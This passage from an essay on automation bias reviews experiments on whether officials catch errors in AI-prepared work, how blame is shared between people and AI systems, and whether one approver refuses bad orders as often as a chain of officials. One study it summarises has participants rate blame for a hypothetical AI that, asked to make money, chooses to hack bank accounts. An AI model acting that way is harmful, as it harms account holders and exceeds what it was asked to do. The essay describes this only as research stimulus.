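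The students also did not trust the aid blindly. On average they thought it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, but they still missed events it did not announce. In a later experiment with 144 students, Skitka found that teaching people about both kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but did not reduce the number of events they missed. This fits Alberdi et al.'s warning that the term "over-reliance" can mislead people about why users miss what an alerting system did not flag, and lead them to choose remedies, such as training, that address only some of the causes.

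Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. They later said the warning alone would not have justified doing so. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots explaining their decisions tended to "remember" signs of trouble that had never appeared. An inquiry that asks the director whether the file supported a termination may therefore get a sincere but wrong answer.

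### Contrary evidence in plain view

The students had several tasks at once, and a gauge they ignored went back to normal after ten seconds. Officials usually have more time, and their files often contain more than the machine's recommendation. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reported three experiments closer to an official's situation. Dutch participants acted as members of a school board and chose which of three new teachers would lose her job.

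For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting her future performance. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe.

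| Participants | Dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher, "algorithm" label | Dismissed her, "consultants" label |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias when they tested whether people followed an algorithm more readily than a human expert. Citizens were not significantly more or less likely to follow advice labelled as coming from an algorithm, and civil servants followed the algorithm less often than they followed the human expert.

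The civil servants answered in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over a childcare benefits scandal involving a discriminatory algorithm. A third of them mentioned the scandal. The label made no significant difference among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms. The extra caution was therefore probably a reaction to the scandal and might fade.

In the second and third studies, the researchers also varied the lowest-scoring teacher's surname. The citizens dismissed her 12.3% of the time when she had a Moroccan surname and 8.6% of the time when she had a typical Dutch one. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, meaning that people follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. They found no sign that the algorithm label strengthened this tendency. The evidence for selective adherence is modest, since the difference is statistically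 significant only on a one-sided test, which checks only for a difference in the predicted direction.

The civil servants did the opposite. They dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan surname 5.0% of the time and the one with the Dutch surname 8.3% of the time. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc again think the scandal is the most likely reason, but they accept that officials may have wanted to appear unprejudiced in a survey run by a government-linked panel. If selective adherence is real, the director might be least likely to question the benefits list where it confirms a suspicion about a group of claimants.

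These experiments hardly tested whether people notice errors, because the contrary evidence was in the same small table as the score and participants had only three teachers to compare. The results do suggest that most people will overrule a machine when they see good evidence against its recommendation right beside it. A director who sees only the system's own reasons for each termination doesn't have such evidence.

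Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, made the evidence just as easy to see and found more deference to the machine. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise, a list of which of its five answers were right, and a score of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI system. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8 and others saw work that deserved 2, so the score was either too harsh or too generous. The teachers then gave their own grades.

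When teachers were given a score that was too harsh, the grades they gave were an average of 1.38 points from the fair grade if they thought the score came from a colleague, and 1.58 points if they thought it came from an AI. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the distance from the fair grade by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the score was too generous, the label made no significant difference. Wrongly stopping someone's payments is also a harsh mistake, so a director may be slow to correct it when an AI prepared the decision.

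Rigissa Megalokonomou explained the pattern in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The paper also reports that teachers corrected less of the harsh error when they saw the AI as responsible for its score. These explanations are less certain than the main result because the teachers rated the grader only after giving their own grades, and on average they rated AI graders lower than human ones.

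The teachers almost certainly noticed the errors, despite the paper's title, because the list told them how many answers were right. They seem to have been reluctant to move far from a score that someone or something else had already given. Even when the harsh score came from a colleague, their grades were off by nearly half of the original three points.

### Whether training and experience help

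Officials who use a system at work may become better than the public at judging when to trust it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, looked for such a difference among future army officers. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point each classified ten aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each aircraft.

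After most answers, the cadets received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing, and made the suggestions right or wrong at random. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under who had done the same task in a nine-country survey in 2022.

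| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer after a suggestion | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Changed it when the adviser was extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed it when the adviser was still undergoing testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, in the easier rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |

The rates for changing answers are higher in the paper's summary statistics, at 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, but the cadets' rate is well below the public's in both sets of figures. Neither group responded significantly more to the AI than to the human analyst. Kahn and colleagues also looked at only the easier rounds in which the AI was wrong. After adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, they estimated that cadets followed the AI 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

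Unlike the public, the cadets took account of how well tested their adviser was. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference. They report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure may be too high, because they counted an unchanged answer as a rejection, possibly even when the AI had agreed with it.

The three-year gap between the surveys weakens the comparison. AI tools became much more familiar after 2022, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that this explains some of the cadets' greater experience with AI. They defend the comparison by arguing that identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and that the average person still knows little about AI. But the groups also differed in that the cadets were at an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. Cadets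 also identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public, barely better than guessing. People who can do a task well have better grounds for ignoring bad advice, and adjusting for five practice rounds may not fully remove that advantage.

Even a fair comparison would have covered only errors of commission, because the task never required the cadets to spot a problem that the AI had failed to mention. The cadets also always answered before receiving any advice, whereas an approver normally sees the machine's proposal first.

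More experience does not reliably mean less bias. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn analysed the full 2022 survey of 9,000 adults and found a pattern resembling the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident until they learn more. Among the Greek teachers, deference to harsh AI scores was clearest in those who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, though the differences from other teachers were uncertain. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

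Experts can also trust a machine too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. Yet in another study that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, wrong AI suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms. Both findings can hold because a radiologist can be generally too sceptical of a system and still miss a tumour that it failed to mark.

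### Long drafts

A lawyer who has ten minutes to approve an AI-written memo has a harder task than the participants in these experiments, who could compare the machine's advice with a gauge, a written evaluation or the shape of a wing. If the memo leaves out a court decision that defeats its argument, reading the memo won't reveal the omission. If the memo cites 40 cases and each takes 15 minutes to check, checking them all would take ten hours, and the lawyer might still not find the missing decision.

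People tend to trust a machine more when its work is hard to check. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants, cites an earlier review that linked undue trust to the complexity of checking a system's output and to the system's accuracy. AI-written legal drafts could well be both hard to check and mostly accurate, and their mistakes may be rare enough that the lawyer stops expecting any. The cadets, by contrast, received suggestions that were as likely to be wrong as right.

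Romeo and Conti found that an AI system's explanations often fail to make people's decisions more accurate. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. This is a particular problem for legal and policy drafts, which consist largely of explanation. A lawyer reviewing an AI-written memo has to judge its conclusion from reasons the same system wrote.

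Fluent writing may make bad arguments harder to spot. When a junior colleague misunderstands the law, the memo may be confusing or heavily hedged, so the lawyer reviewing it knows where to look. A language model can write as smoothly about a weak argument as a strong one. This is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it.

*Bias in the Loop* tested a task closer to office work, though still a short one. Its 2,784 participants checked whether an AI had extracted the right values from tables in companies' greenhouse gas reports, and could accept each value or flag it as incorrect. A reader can check an emissions figure, like an income figure in a claimant's file, by finding the correct number and comparing the two. The experiment is therefore a better model for the director's list than for the lawyer's memo, where the flaw may be a misleading summary of a case or a missing counterargument.

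Many flaws in a memo are also matters of judgment. Two competent lawyers may disagree about whether an argument is weak, so a reviewer with doubts can attribute them to a difference of opinion. In the Greek experiment, humanities teachers deferred to harsh AI scores, but the scores had no clear effect on science and mathematics teachers. Goulas and colleagues suggest that people may rely on a machine more when the standards are ambiguous, although every teacher in the experiment had the same kind of list of right and wrong answers.

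Short experiments may instead overstate the danger. The cadets had seconds to decide, and time pressure may have made their errors more common, whereas officials can take a week over an important memo. A long draft also gives its reader more chances to find something wrong, and one serious flaw is enough to justify refusing it. If the lawyer had only a 20% chance of noticing any given flaw, she would notice at least one of ten separate flaws about 89% of the time, but she would miss a single decisive omission 80% of the time. Short experiments are therefore most likely to understate the danger from a draft with only one serious flaw.

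### Noticing and refusing

Missed errors alone could greatly reduce the number of refusals. Suppose officials notice 97% of bad orders without a machine and 59% with one, the rates for the six unannounced events in the flight simulator. If both groups refuse the same share of the bad orders they notice, the officials with a machine refuse about two-fifths fewer, though they may feel just as responsible and be no more afraid of the minister. The simulator's rates probably do not apply to a benefits office, but the calculation shows how missed errors could cause a drop in refusals that looks like a loss of conscience.

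Failure to notice errors best explains a harmful approval when the harm depends on a detail, such as an outdated income record or a missing precedent. It does not explain the approval of an order that is obviously wrong as written, such as an instruction to stop payments to everyone with a foreign surname. A director can see what is wrong with that order without checking any files. If the director approves it, the cause must be how responsible the director feels, the consequences of refusing, or whether the director objects to the policy at all.

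Officials may miss errors partly because they feel less responsible for the work. In the flight simulator, students who said the aid let them "off-load responsibility" missed more events (a correlation of about 0.4) and followed more wrong instructions (about 0.7). Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors, although the researchers' attempt to make pilots accountable had no significant effect. These are correlations, and careful people may be more likely to feel accountable. But if feeling responsible does make people check, machine preparation could lead to missed errors partly by weakening that feeling.

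Officials sometimes have no real chance to check the work. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that errors caused by an unreasonable workload can fall outside automation bias. When the agency gives the director one evening to check 4,000 names and withholds the records, the director's failure to find the mistakes is weak evidence of how much the director trusts machines or feels responsible.

Officials may also know that a system makes mistakes without knowing which of its outputs are wrong. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which people classified samples with help from an AI that gave some biased advice. Afterwards, 93% of participants who had been warned about errors said they had detected some, as did 82% of those who had not. On average, those who reported errors thought that between a fifth and a quarter of the AI's recommendations were wrong. If a director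 believes that about a benefits list, not knowing which names are wrong is a poor excuse for approving it, because the director could send the whole list back for checking.

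## Who is blamed when a person follows AI advice

If the director approves the list unchecked and a newspaper later reports the mistakes, the director and the public can each hold the system that chose the names partly responsible. If the director assigns it more responsibility than the public does, approving the list was riskier for the director than it felt. Researchers have mostly studied these judgments separately, asking either how responsible people feel after deciding with a machine's help or how harshly others judge them for it.

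### How people judge themselves

Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, ran an experiment with 399 people in Jena, Germany, most of them students. Deciders chose between an equal split of 10 euros each and a selfish split that gave deciders 12 euros and another participant 2. Some deciders chose alone. Others shared the choice with a second person or a computer, and the selfish split went ahead only if both partners chose it. The computer chose each option as often as people had in earlier sessions, and participants knew this. About 60 people made the choice in each version, and the rest only received money.

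A decider with a partner could always prevent the selfish split by choosing the equal one, just as the director can always refuse. Even so, people who shared the choice with another person rated their responsibility for the outcome 14 points lower on a 100-point scale than people who chose alone. People who shared it with a computer rated theirs about 2 points lower than those who shared it with a person, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

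Guilt changed less. Deciders said how guilty they would feel if the selfish split went ahead, and their answers did not differ significantly between the three versions. Selfish choices were most common with a human partner and least common among people deciding alone, but these differences were not significant either.

The experiment had so few deciders that it could have missed a modest difference between human and computer partners. Within its margin of error, a computer could lower felt responsibility by anywhere from 4 points less to 9 points more than a person does. A conference version (Strobel and Kirchkamp, 2017) reported a strong effect on responsibility, but the journal version (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2019) reports none. The computer also had a vote but gave no advice, so participants had no expert to defer to. Advice may work similarly, though. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate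 Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) cites earlier work in which people felt that they shared responsibility to the same extent whether a person or an AI had advised them.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found that people accept more responsibility for a mistake when their teammate is an AI than when it is another person. In four online studies, 1,801 participants read about a two-member team that processed bank loans. An investigation found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but did not establish which member was at fault. Participants then divided responsibility between a human team member and a teammate, who was either an AI system or another person. Some imagined being the human team member, while others judged a stranger. The table gives the human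 team member's average share of responsibility out of 100.

| Mistake | Person judged | Share beside an AI | Share beside a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (study 1) | Oneself | 48 | 41 |
| Loans too large to repay (study 3) | Oneself | 59 | 48 |
| Discrimination (study 4) | Oneself | 56 | 45 |
| Discrimination (study 4) | Someone else | 64 | 55 |
| Falsified records (study 2) | Someone else | 65 | 51 |
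| Filing error (study 2) | Someone else | 65 | 54 |

The way the researchers asked the question may partly explain the conflict with the Jena experiment. Participants had to divide a fixed total, so anyone who thought a machine could bear little responsibility had to assign more to the human, even if they felt no worse about the mistake. Kirchkamp and Strobel asked deciders to rate their own responsibility without dividing a total. The bank employees were also imaginary, so participants could accept responsibility without facing any consequences.

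Nobody in the bank studies imagined working alone, and people who judged themselves still gave the AI between 41 and 52 points out of 100. A director who works with an AI system might therefore feel more responsible than one who works with a colleague, as the single-approver view predicts, but less responsible than one who prepared the whole order alone.

### How others judge them

Because people can say they blame someone without being willing to act on it, Leib and colleagues made punishment cost money. Sixty people chose between keeping 100 points, later exchanged for cash, and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offset charity. Before choosing, some read advice to take either the selfish or the generous option, written by a person or by the language model GPT-4. A representative sample of 633 Americans then learned about the choices and the type of advice. They could spend up to 20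 of their own points on each case, and each point spent took three points from the person who had made the choice.

Of the 633, 478 punished somebody at least once. Including those who never punished anyone, participants spent an average of:

- 5.4 points on someone who chose selfishly without advice
- 4.3 points on someone who followed selfish advice
- 6.1 points on someone who chose selfishly after advice to be generous

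Following selfish advice therefore reduced the punishment by about a fifth. People who had followed an AI lost almost exactly as much as people who had followed a human. Participants assigned slightly more responsibility to human advisers who had recommended the selfish choice (38 out of 100) than to AI advisers who had done so (36). Leib and colleagues suggest that this difference may have been too small to affect punishment, or that participants did not want to pay to act on it. Participants could not punish the adviser, which may also have kept their attention on the person who chose.

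Other experiments suggest that AI advice partly shields decision-makers from blame. *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) summarises a study of scenarios about courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare. Participants held a biased decision-maker less responsible when either an AI or a human adviser had contributed, and the reduction was about the same. *Hiding Behind Machines* describes a laboratory experiment in which machines seemed to shield decision-makers more than people did, because decision-makers could rid themselves of guilt more easily by delegating to a machine. But that experiment involved delegating the decision, which an approver still has to make.

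In the bank studies, observers also gave the human a larger share of the responsibility when the human was paired with an AI. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to perceived autonomy, meaning how free someone seems to act on their own choices. Observers may see the AI as bound by its instructions and role, and the human as able to question or override it. In study 2, differences in perceived autonomy accounted statistically for about 5 of the 12 extra points the human received. Beliefs about the AI's mental abilities, such as telling right from wrong, did not explain the effect in study 4. However, the researchers measured perceived autonomy after participants had assigned responsibility and did not vary it, so they cannot show that it caused the difference.

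Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied how much choice each party had. Their participants read about a human and an AI who together stole money by hacking bank accounts. In some versions the human gave the instruction and the AI carried it out, and in others they swapped roles. Participants rated each one's blame from 0 to 100, and the two ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total.

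| What happened | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human tells AI to hack accounts, and it does | 87 | 47 |
| AI tells human to hack accounts, and the human does | 87 | 57 |
| Human asks AI to make money, and it chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| AI asks human to make money, and the human chooses hacking | 94 | 26 |

Participants blamed the AI much less when it had followed a specific order than when it had chosen the crime on its own. But they blamed a human who followed an AI's order as much as one who had ordered the AI to commit the same crime. This fits the autonomy explanation, because people probably assume that a human can disobey a machine more easily than a machine can disobey a human.

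No version included an approver. The leaders of the benefits agency, who ask for savings and let the system pick the names, resemble the human who asks only for money. The director resembles the human who hacks on the AI's instructions, because the machine specifies the action and the director takes the last step. These results suggest that observers would blame the director heavily but still place some blame on the machine. They might be more lenient toward the director if they understood that the mistakes may be impossible to spot on the screen, whereas robbing bank accounts is obviously wrong.

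Carro and Lagnado also tested the effect of telling participants that the company behind the system had either skipped security tests or ignored their results. Learning about the company lowered participants' ratings of the human user, especially when the AI had chosen the method, but barely changed their ratings of the AI. A director might therefore benefit more from evidence of the contractor's negligence than from blaming the software.

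### Blame for a judge

Observers might expect more independence from a public official than from a bank employee. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) tested how the American public views a judge who uses an algorithm. About 2,800 people read about a judge who gave a repeat drunk driver probation instead of prison. The driver then killed a pedestrian while driving drunk again. In some versions the judge had decided alone, and in others an algorithm, a probation officer or both had recommended either probation or prison.

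Following the algorithm did not protect the judge from blame. Compared with blame for a judge who decided alone, average blame was higher by 9% of the scale when the judge followed the algorithm's advice to grant probation, and by about 6% when the judge overruled its advice to choose prison. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a probation officer made no significant difference. People also blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but this did not reduce their blame of the judge.

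These increases were small, and in a follow-up with 1,423 people they were no longer statistically significant. The evidence that algorithms fail to protect judges from blame is therefore stronger than the evidence that they increase it. Many respondents in the follow-up thought that a judge who followed the algorithm should have relied more on personal judgment, and they blamed the judge more. One wrote that judges "hold the office." Judges' duty to exercise independent judgment may explain why Ozer and colleagues found no reduction in blame, while Leib and colleagues found a reduction of about a fifth in an investment game, where participants have no such duty. Officials who approve AI-prepared actions have the same duty as judges.

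Respondents disagreed about when a judge should overrule an algorithm. Those who trusted experts most blamed a judge who overruled one about 33% more than those who trusted experts least did. If a director rejects the system's list and some of the people on it turn out to be committing fraud, people who trust the system's designers could likewise criticize the director.

The driver's case involved a decision that was too lenient, whereas the benefits order does harm by being too harsh. The researchers did not test whether people judge both kinds of mistake in the same way. They also measured only public opinion. A minister, a court or a disciplinary panel might be more willing to excuse an official who had used an approved tool.

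### Whether approval is riskier than it feels

If observers blame the approver fully while the approver feels partly excused, the approver will underestimate the personal risk of signing. The experiments support a weaker version of this claim, because observers in some of them blame a person less for following advice, although perhaps not an official. The approver's sense of being excused seems to come from having any partner in the decision, since a computer lowered felt responsibility no more clearly than a person did.

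The fourth bank study gives the most direct comparison because it used the same scale for people's judgments of themselves and observers' judgments of them. People who imagined working with an AI gave themselves 56 out of 100 points of responsibility, while observers gave 64 to someone in the same position. With a human colleague, the figures were 45 and 55. People held themselves less responsible than observers did in both cases, and the gap was no wider with an AI (8 points) than with a human colleague (10 points).

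None of these experiments asked deciders to predict how much blame they would receive, and people who feel excused don't necessarily expect others to excuse them. A director might feel that the system is responsible for the mistakes and still expect to lose the job over them.

A director who misjudges how much of the blame they will take may still make the same decision. Suppose, as before, that taking the blame for a scandal would be 50 times as bad for the director as the trouble caused by refusing. A purely self-interested director who expects all of the blame should refuse whenever the chance of a scandal is above 2%. That threshold rises to 2.5% if the director expects a fifth of the blame to fall on the system, and to 4% if they expect half to. The mistake therefore changes the decision only for orders whose risk lies between 2% and the higher threshold, and would not lead the director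 to approve an order that seemed likely to end in a scandal.

### Whether expected blame changes decisions

The best evidence about real officials comes from Kentucky. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied how judges there set bail, the conditions for releasing an arrested person from jail before trial. From March 2011, court staff used a checklist to predict whether a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. Out of a possible 24 points, a score of up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate, and 14 or more as high. Staff could tell the judge the risk level during a short phone call.

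In June 2011, a new law recommended releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. Judges could still override the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk." The checklist did not change, so Albright could separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction.

In her model, a judge compares two expected costs:

- Cost of requiring money = chance that the defendant stays in jail × cost to the judge of detaining someone
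- Cost of lenient bail = chance of misconduct × cost to the judge of getting the blame for it

If the recommendation only conveyed the prediction, judges who already knew the risk level should have made the same decisions as before. But if judges could answer critics by pointing to the recommendation, they would face less blame when misconduct followed a lenient decision, and lenient decisions should become more common.

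Albright tested this on about 131,000 cases, using two comparisons. The first compared the change in lenient decisions after the law for low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation. This difference-in-differences design removes the effect of anything that changed for all defendants equally. The second was limited to defendants with scores close to the cut-off of 14, who were similar to one another, and measured how the difference between those just below and just above it changed after the law. Lenient decisions rose by about 50% in the first comparison and about 40% in the second.

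Those estimates could be too high, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may previously have ignored. Albright checked the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not, and estimated that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the rest, she concluded that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with minor charges and no risk factors, for whom the label would have given a judge no new information.

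Albright's study is strong evidence that recommendations change decisions, but weaker evidence that fear of blame is the reason. Albright did not measure how much blame judges expected. They may have followed the recommendation because the legislature had made its wishes clear, or because overriding it took slightly more effort. She does cite examples consistent with fear of blame. Judges in New York City routinely said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to. A Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for removal partly because the low bail for someone who later committed a lethal crime did not match the risk assessment.

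If Albright is right, Kentucky's judges expected a protection from blame that Ozer's respondents did not give. This is the closest evidence that officials underestimate the blame for following a machine, but the judges may have been thinking of criticism from legislators rather than the public. A legislature that has recommended leniency can hardly attack a judge for following its advice. An agency's AI system would give officials less of this protection if only a contractor endorsed its recommendations.

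*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a study of judicial elections, gives clearer evidence that scrutiny changes behaviour. Judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before a competitive partisan election. Their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. The extra detentions hardly changed the rate of pretrial misconduct.

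Voters are more likely to hear about a released defendant who commits a crime than about one who stayed in jail needlessly, so a judge seeking re-election has a reason to detain. The benefits director's incentive also depends on which mistakes attract attention. A director who fears blame has a reason to approve the list if newspapers mostly report fraud, and to refuse it if they mostly report on families who wrongly lost their payments.

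## One approver compared with a chain of officials

Replacing four of the five officials with software removes four people who might have refused the benefits order. The remaining director may feel more responsible for the order, but this makes up for the loss only if the director becomes much more likely to refuse it.

### The arithmetic of refusal

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of the five officials has a 10% chance of refusing a bad order, and that they decide independently. All five would approve it 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so at least one would refuse 41% of the time. To match them, a sole approver would have to refuse 41% of bad orders.

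Diffusion of responsibility makes it easier for a sole approver to stop as many bad orders as a chain of officials. If sharing the order cuts each official's chance of refusing from 10% to 8%, the chance that at least one of five officials refuses is only 34%. A sole approver who refuses 40% of the time would then stop more bad orders than the chain. This result would support people who extend Hamilton's argument for a single executive to refusals.

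To do as well as the chain, the sole approver must still refuse five times as often as each official in it. In the seizure experiment, students who thought they were alone helped in time 2.7 times as often as those in the largest groups (85% against 31%). If a sole approver were likewise 2.7 times as likely to refuse as each official in the chain, they would refuse 22% of the time and do worse than the chain. But if being alone multiplied the odds of refusing by the same factor as the odds of helping, the sole approver would refuse 52% of the time and do better. An experiment on helping a stranger can't show which calculation applies to officials.

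The comparison also changes if the officials resemble one another or if the minister can choose who signs. Each row after the first changes one assumption, again with invented numbers.

| Assumption | Chance that five officials stop a bad order | Chance that a sole approver does |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone decides independently | 34% | 40% |
| Half of bad orders have no visible flaw | 29% | 40% |
| Staff in half of all agencies are loyal to the minister | 30% | 40% |
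| The minister puts a loyalist in one post | 30% | 2% |
| The minister can replace whoever refuses, once per post | 3% | 16% |

In the second row, all five officials read the same file, which shows nothing wrong for half of the bad orders. Each official refuses 16% of the bad orders that have a visible flaw, which keeps the average at 8%, but their refusals now fall on the same orders, and five refusals of one order have no more effect than one. To keep an average of 40%, the sole approver must refuse four out of five bad orders with a visible flaw, which is a lot to expect.

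Shared loyalty has a similar effect. In the third row, half of the agencies are loyal, and each official in a chain refuses 1% of bad orders in those agencies and 15% in the others. In a loyal agency, somebody in the chain refuses only 5% of the time, well below the average across all the agencies.

A minister who can pick the approver does far more damage where only one person signs. Suppose the minister knows one loyalist who would refuse only 2% of bad orders, and makes that person director. In a chain, the other four officials remain, so the chance that someone refuses a bad order falls from 34% to 30%. With a sole approver, it falls from 40% to 2%. Even in a chain of five such loyalists, at least one would refuse about 10% of the time.

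One refusal stops an order only if no substitute signs. In the last row, each replacement is as likely to refuse as the original official, so the order fails only if two people in a row refuse in the same post. That rarely happens in the chain, where the chance at any given post is 8% of 8%, or less than 1%, and the sole approver stops far more bad orders. But if news of the first refusal raised every replacement's chance of refusing to 40%, the chain would stop the order 15% of the time, almost as often as the sole approver. If the minister instead chose loyalists as replacements, either arrangement would stop fewer than 1% of bad orders, and a refusal would achieve only delay and a record of the objection.

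Evidence conflicts on whether one refusal prompts another. Most of Milgram's participants refused after two fellow teachers had done so. Jerry Burger's partial replication, published in 2009, used a single defiant actor. Miller's *Reflections on “Replicating Milgram” (Burger, 2009)* reports that this did not significantly reduce obedience. Burger ended the procedure at 150 volts for ethical reasons, so the two results are not strictly comparable. Two refusals may also be more persuasive than one.

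### How sharing an order affects people

Nobody appears to have directly compared a sole approver of AI-prepared work with a chain of officials approving the same work. Experiments have tested parts of the comparison, but most measured people's feelings or the errors they missed, not their refusals.

Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond self-serving bias*, tested whether people feel less agency merely because somebody else could have acted. Participants took voluntary actions whose outcomes varied in how bad they were, sometimes alongside another player who could also act. They reported less agency when the other player was there, although it was always obvious who had caused the outcome. Scalp electrodes also recorded a weaker brain response to the outcome, which Beyer and colleagues interpret as a sign that people were monitoring outcomes less closely.

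*Losing Control in Social Situations*, a follow-up by the same group, found that participants felt less agency when another player was present, no matter how many points they had lost. This counts against the possibility that they were just shifting blame when things went badly. The researchers suggest that the other person's presence affects people while they are planning and carrying out the action.

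If officials react the same way, a clear record of who did what may not fully restore their sense of agency. The lawyer whose name appears beside the legal clearance may still feel less connected to the result because the director could also have stopped the order. However, losing points in a game is a minor harm, and no one in either experiment was asked to approve or refuse an order.

An Australian experiment by Kilham and Mann (1974) measured refusals in a short chain of command. It separated the transmitter, who passed on the orders, from the executant, who gave the shocks. The 50 executants took their orders from actors posing as fellow volunteers, and 28% obeyed to the end, according to a review of obedience research by Blass (1999). This was the lowest rate Blass found for a standard version of Milgram's experiment. In Milgram's own comparable version, 25 of 40 participants (63%) obeyed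 to the end.

People at the end of a chain can therefore refuse often, even when somebody else has handed them the order. They may do so despite feeling less agency, since Caspar and colleagues found that orders weaken it even when they come from another volunteer who will soon swap roles. Participants in the Australian study may have refused so often because an order from an apparent equal carries less authority than one from a scientist. If so, the result may apply less to officials, who usually take orders from superiors. The sample may also have been unusual, since women obeyed much less than men (16% against 40%), whereas the other eight replications that compared the sexes found no difference.

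By contrast, few of Milgram's participants refused when they only read out the questions. In a real chain, most refusals may likewise come from whoever has to take the decisive step. The invented example assumed that all five officials were equally likely to refuse, but the same 34% chance of a refusal could come from a director who refuses 25% of bad orders and four colleagues who each refuse 3%. If software replaced those four, the director would need to refuse only about a third more often to make up for the loss.

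### Whether extra readers catch more errors

Adding officials also gives the agency more chances to notice a mistake. In the ideal case described in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), if one person finds a fault 70% of the time, two people working independently find it 91% of the time, and three find it 97%. However, Cymek warns that people who check the same work are rarely independent.

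In Skitka's later flight-simulator experiment, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in two-person crews. On average, participants missed 31% of the events that the computer aid failed to announce and followed just over half of its wrong instructions. Having a partner made no significant difference to either. If one person misses 31% of events, two independent people should both miss only about 10%. But the second crew member was a weak check, because they also had 75 multiplication problems to work on and left all the button presses to the first. Officials in a chain often have other work too.

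In Cymek's earlier *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who monitored an automated system with a partner checked it less often and found 25% fewer failures than those who monitored it alone. Even the pair's combined performance was no better than one person's. This loss of effort in groups, which psychologists call social loafing, disappeared when participants expected feedback on their individual performance. An agency might therefore get more from five officials by making each one responsible for a separate check, which is close to Thompson's proposal for more people with precisely defined duties.

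People in Beyer's experiment felt less agency even when they knew who had caused an outcome, while expecting individual feedback kept people's performance from declining in Cymek's. These findings are compatible because an official may feel less connected to a shared order and still check it carefully, knowing that somebody will review the work.

Officials usually check a file in turn, each seeing what the last one did. Cymek's 2024 experiments tested sequential checking by asking people to search 320 simulated mammograms for a hidden letter E. In one experiment, second checkers could not see the first checker's marks, and neither checker reduced their effort. In the other, second checkers saw marks that seemed to come from a very reliable colleague, and they spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for first checkers and 7.6 for people working alone. Only the difference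 from the first checkers was statistically significant.

In the last quarter of the images, where the supposed colleague had marked nothing, a first and second checker together still found more letters than people working alone, averaging 6.1 of the nine against 3.2. A script produced the marks, so these pairs may have been more independent than real colleagues. Pairs raised more false alarms over the whole session (4.3 against 1.6), so a chain of officials might also refuse more sound orders.

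Cymek also describes a study of document checking, which is closer to office work. Second readers spent less time checking and missed more errors when the first reader had been highly reliable, but not when the first reader had been less reliable. The lawyer might therefore check a file less carefully when the caseworker has been reliable.

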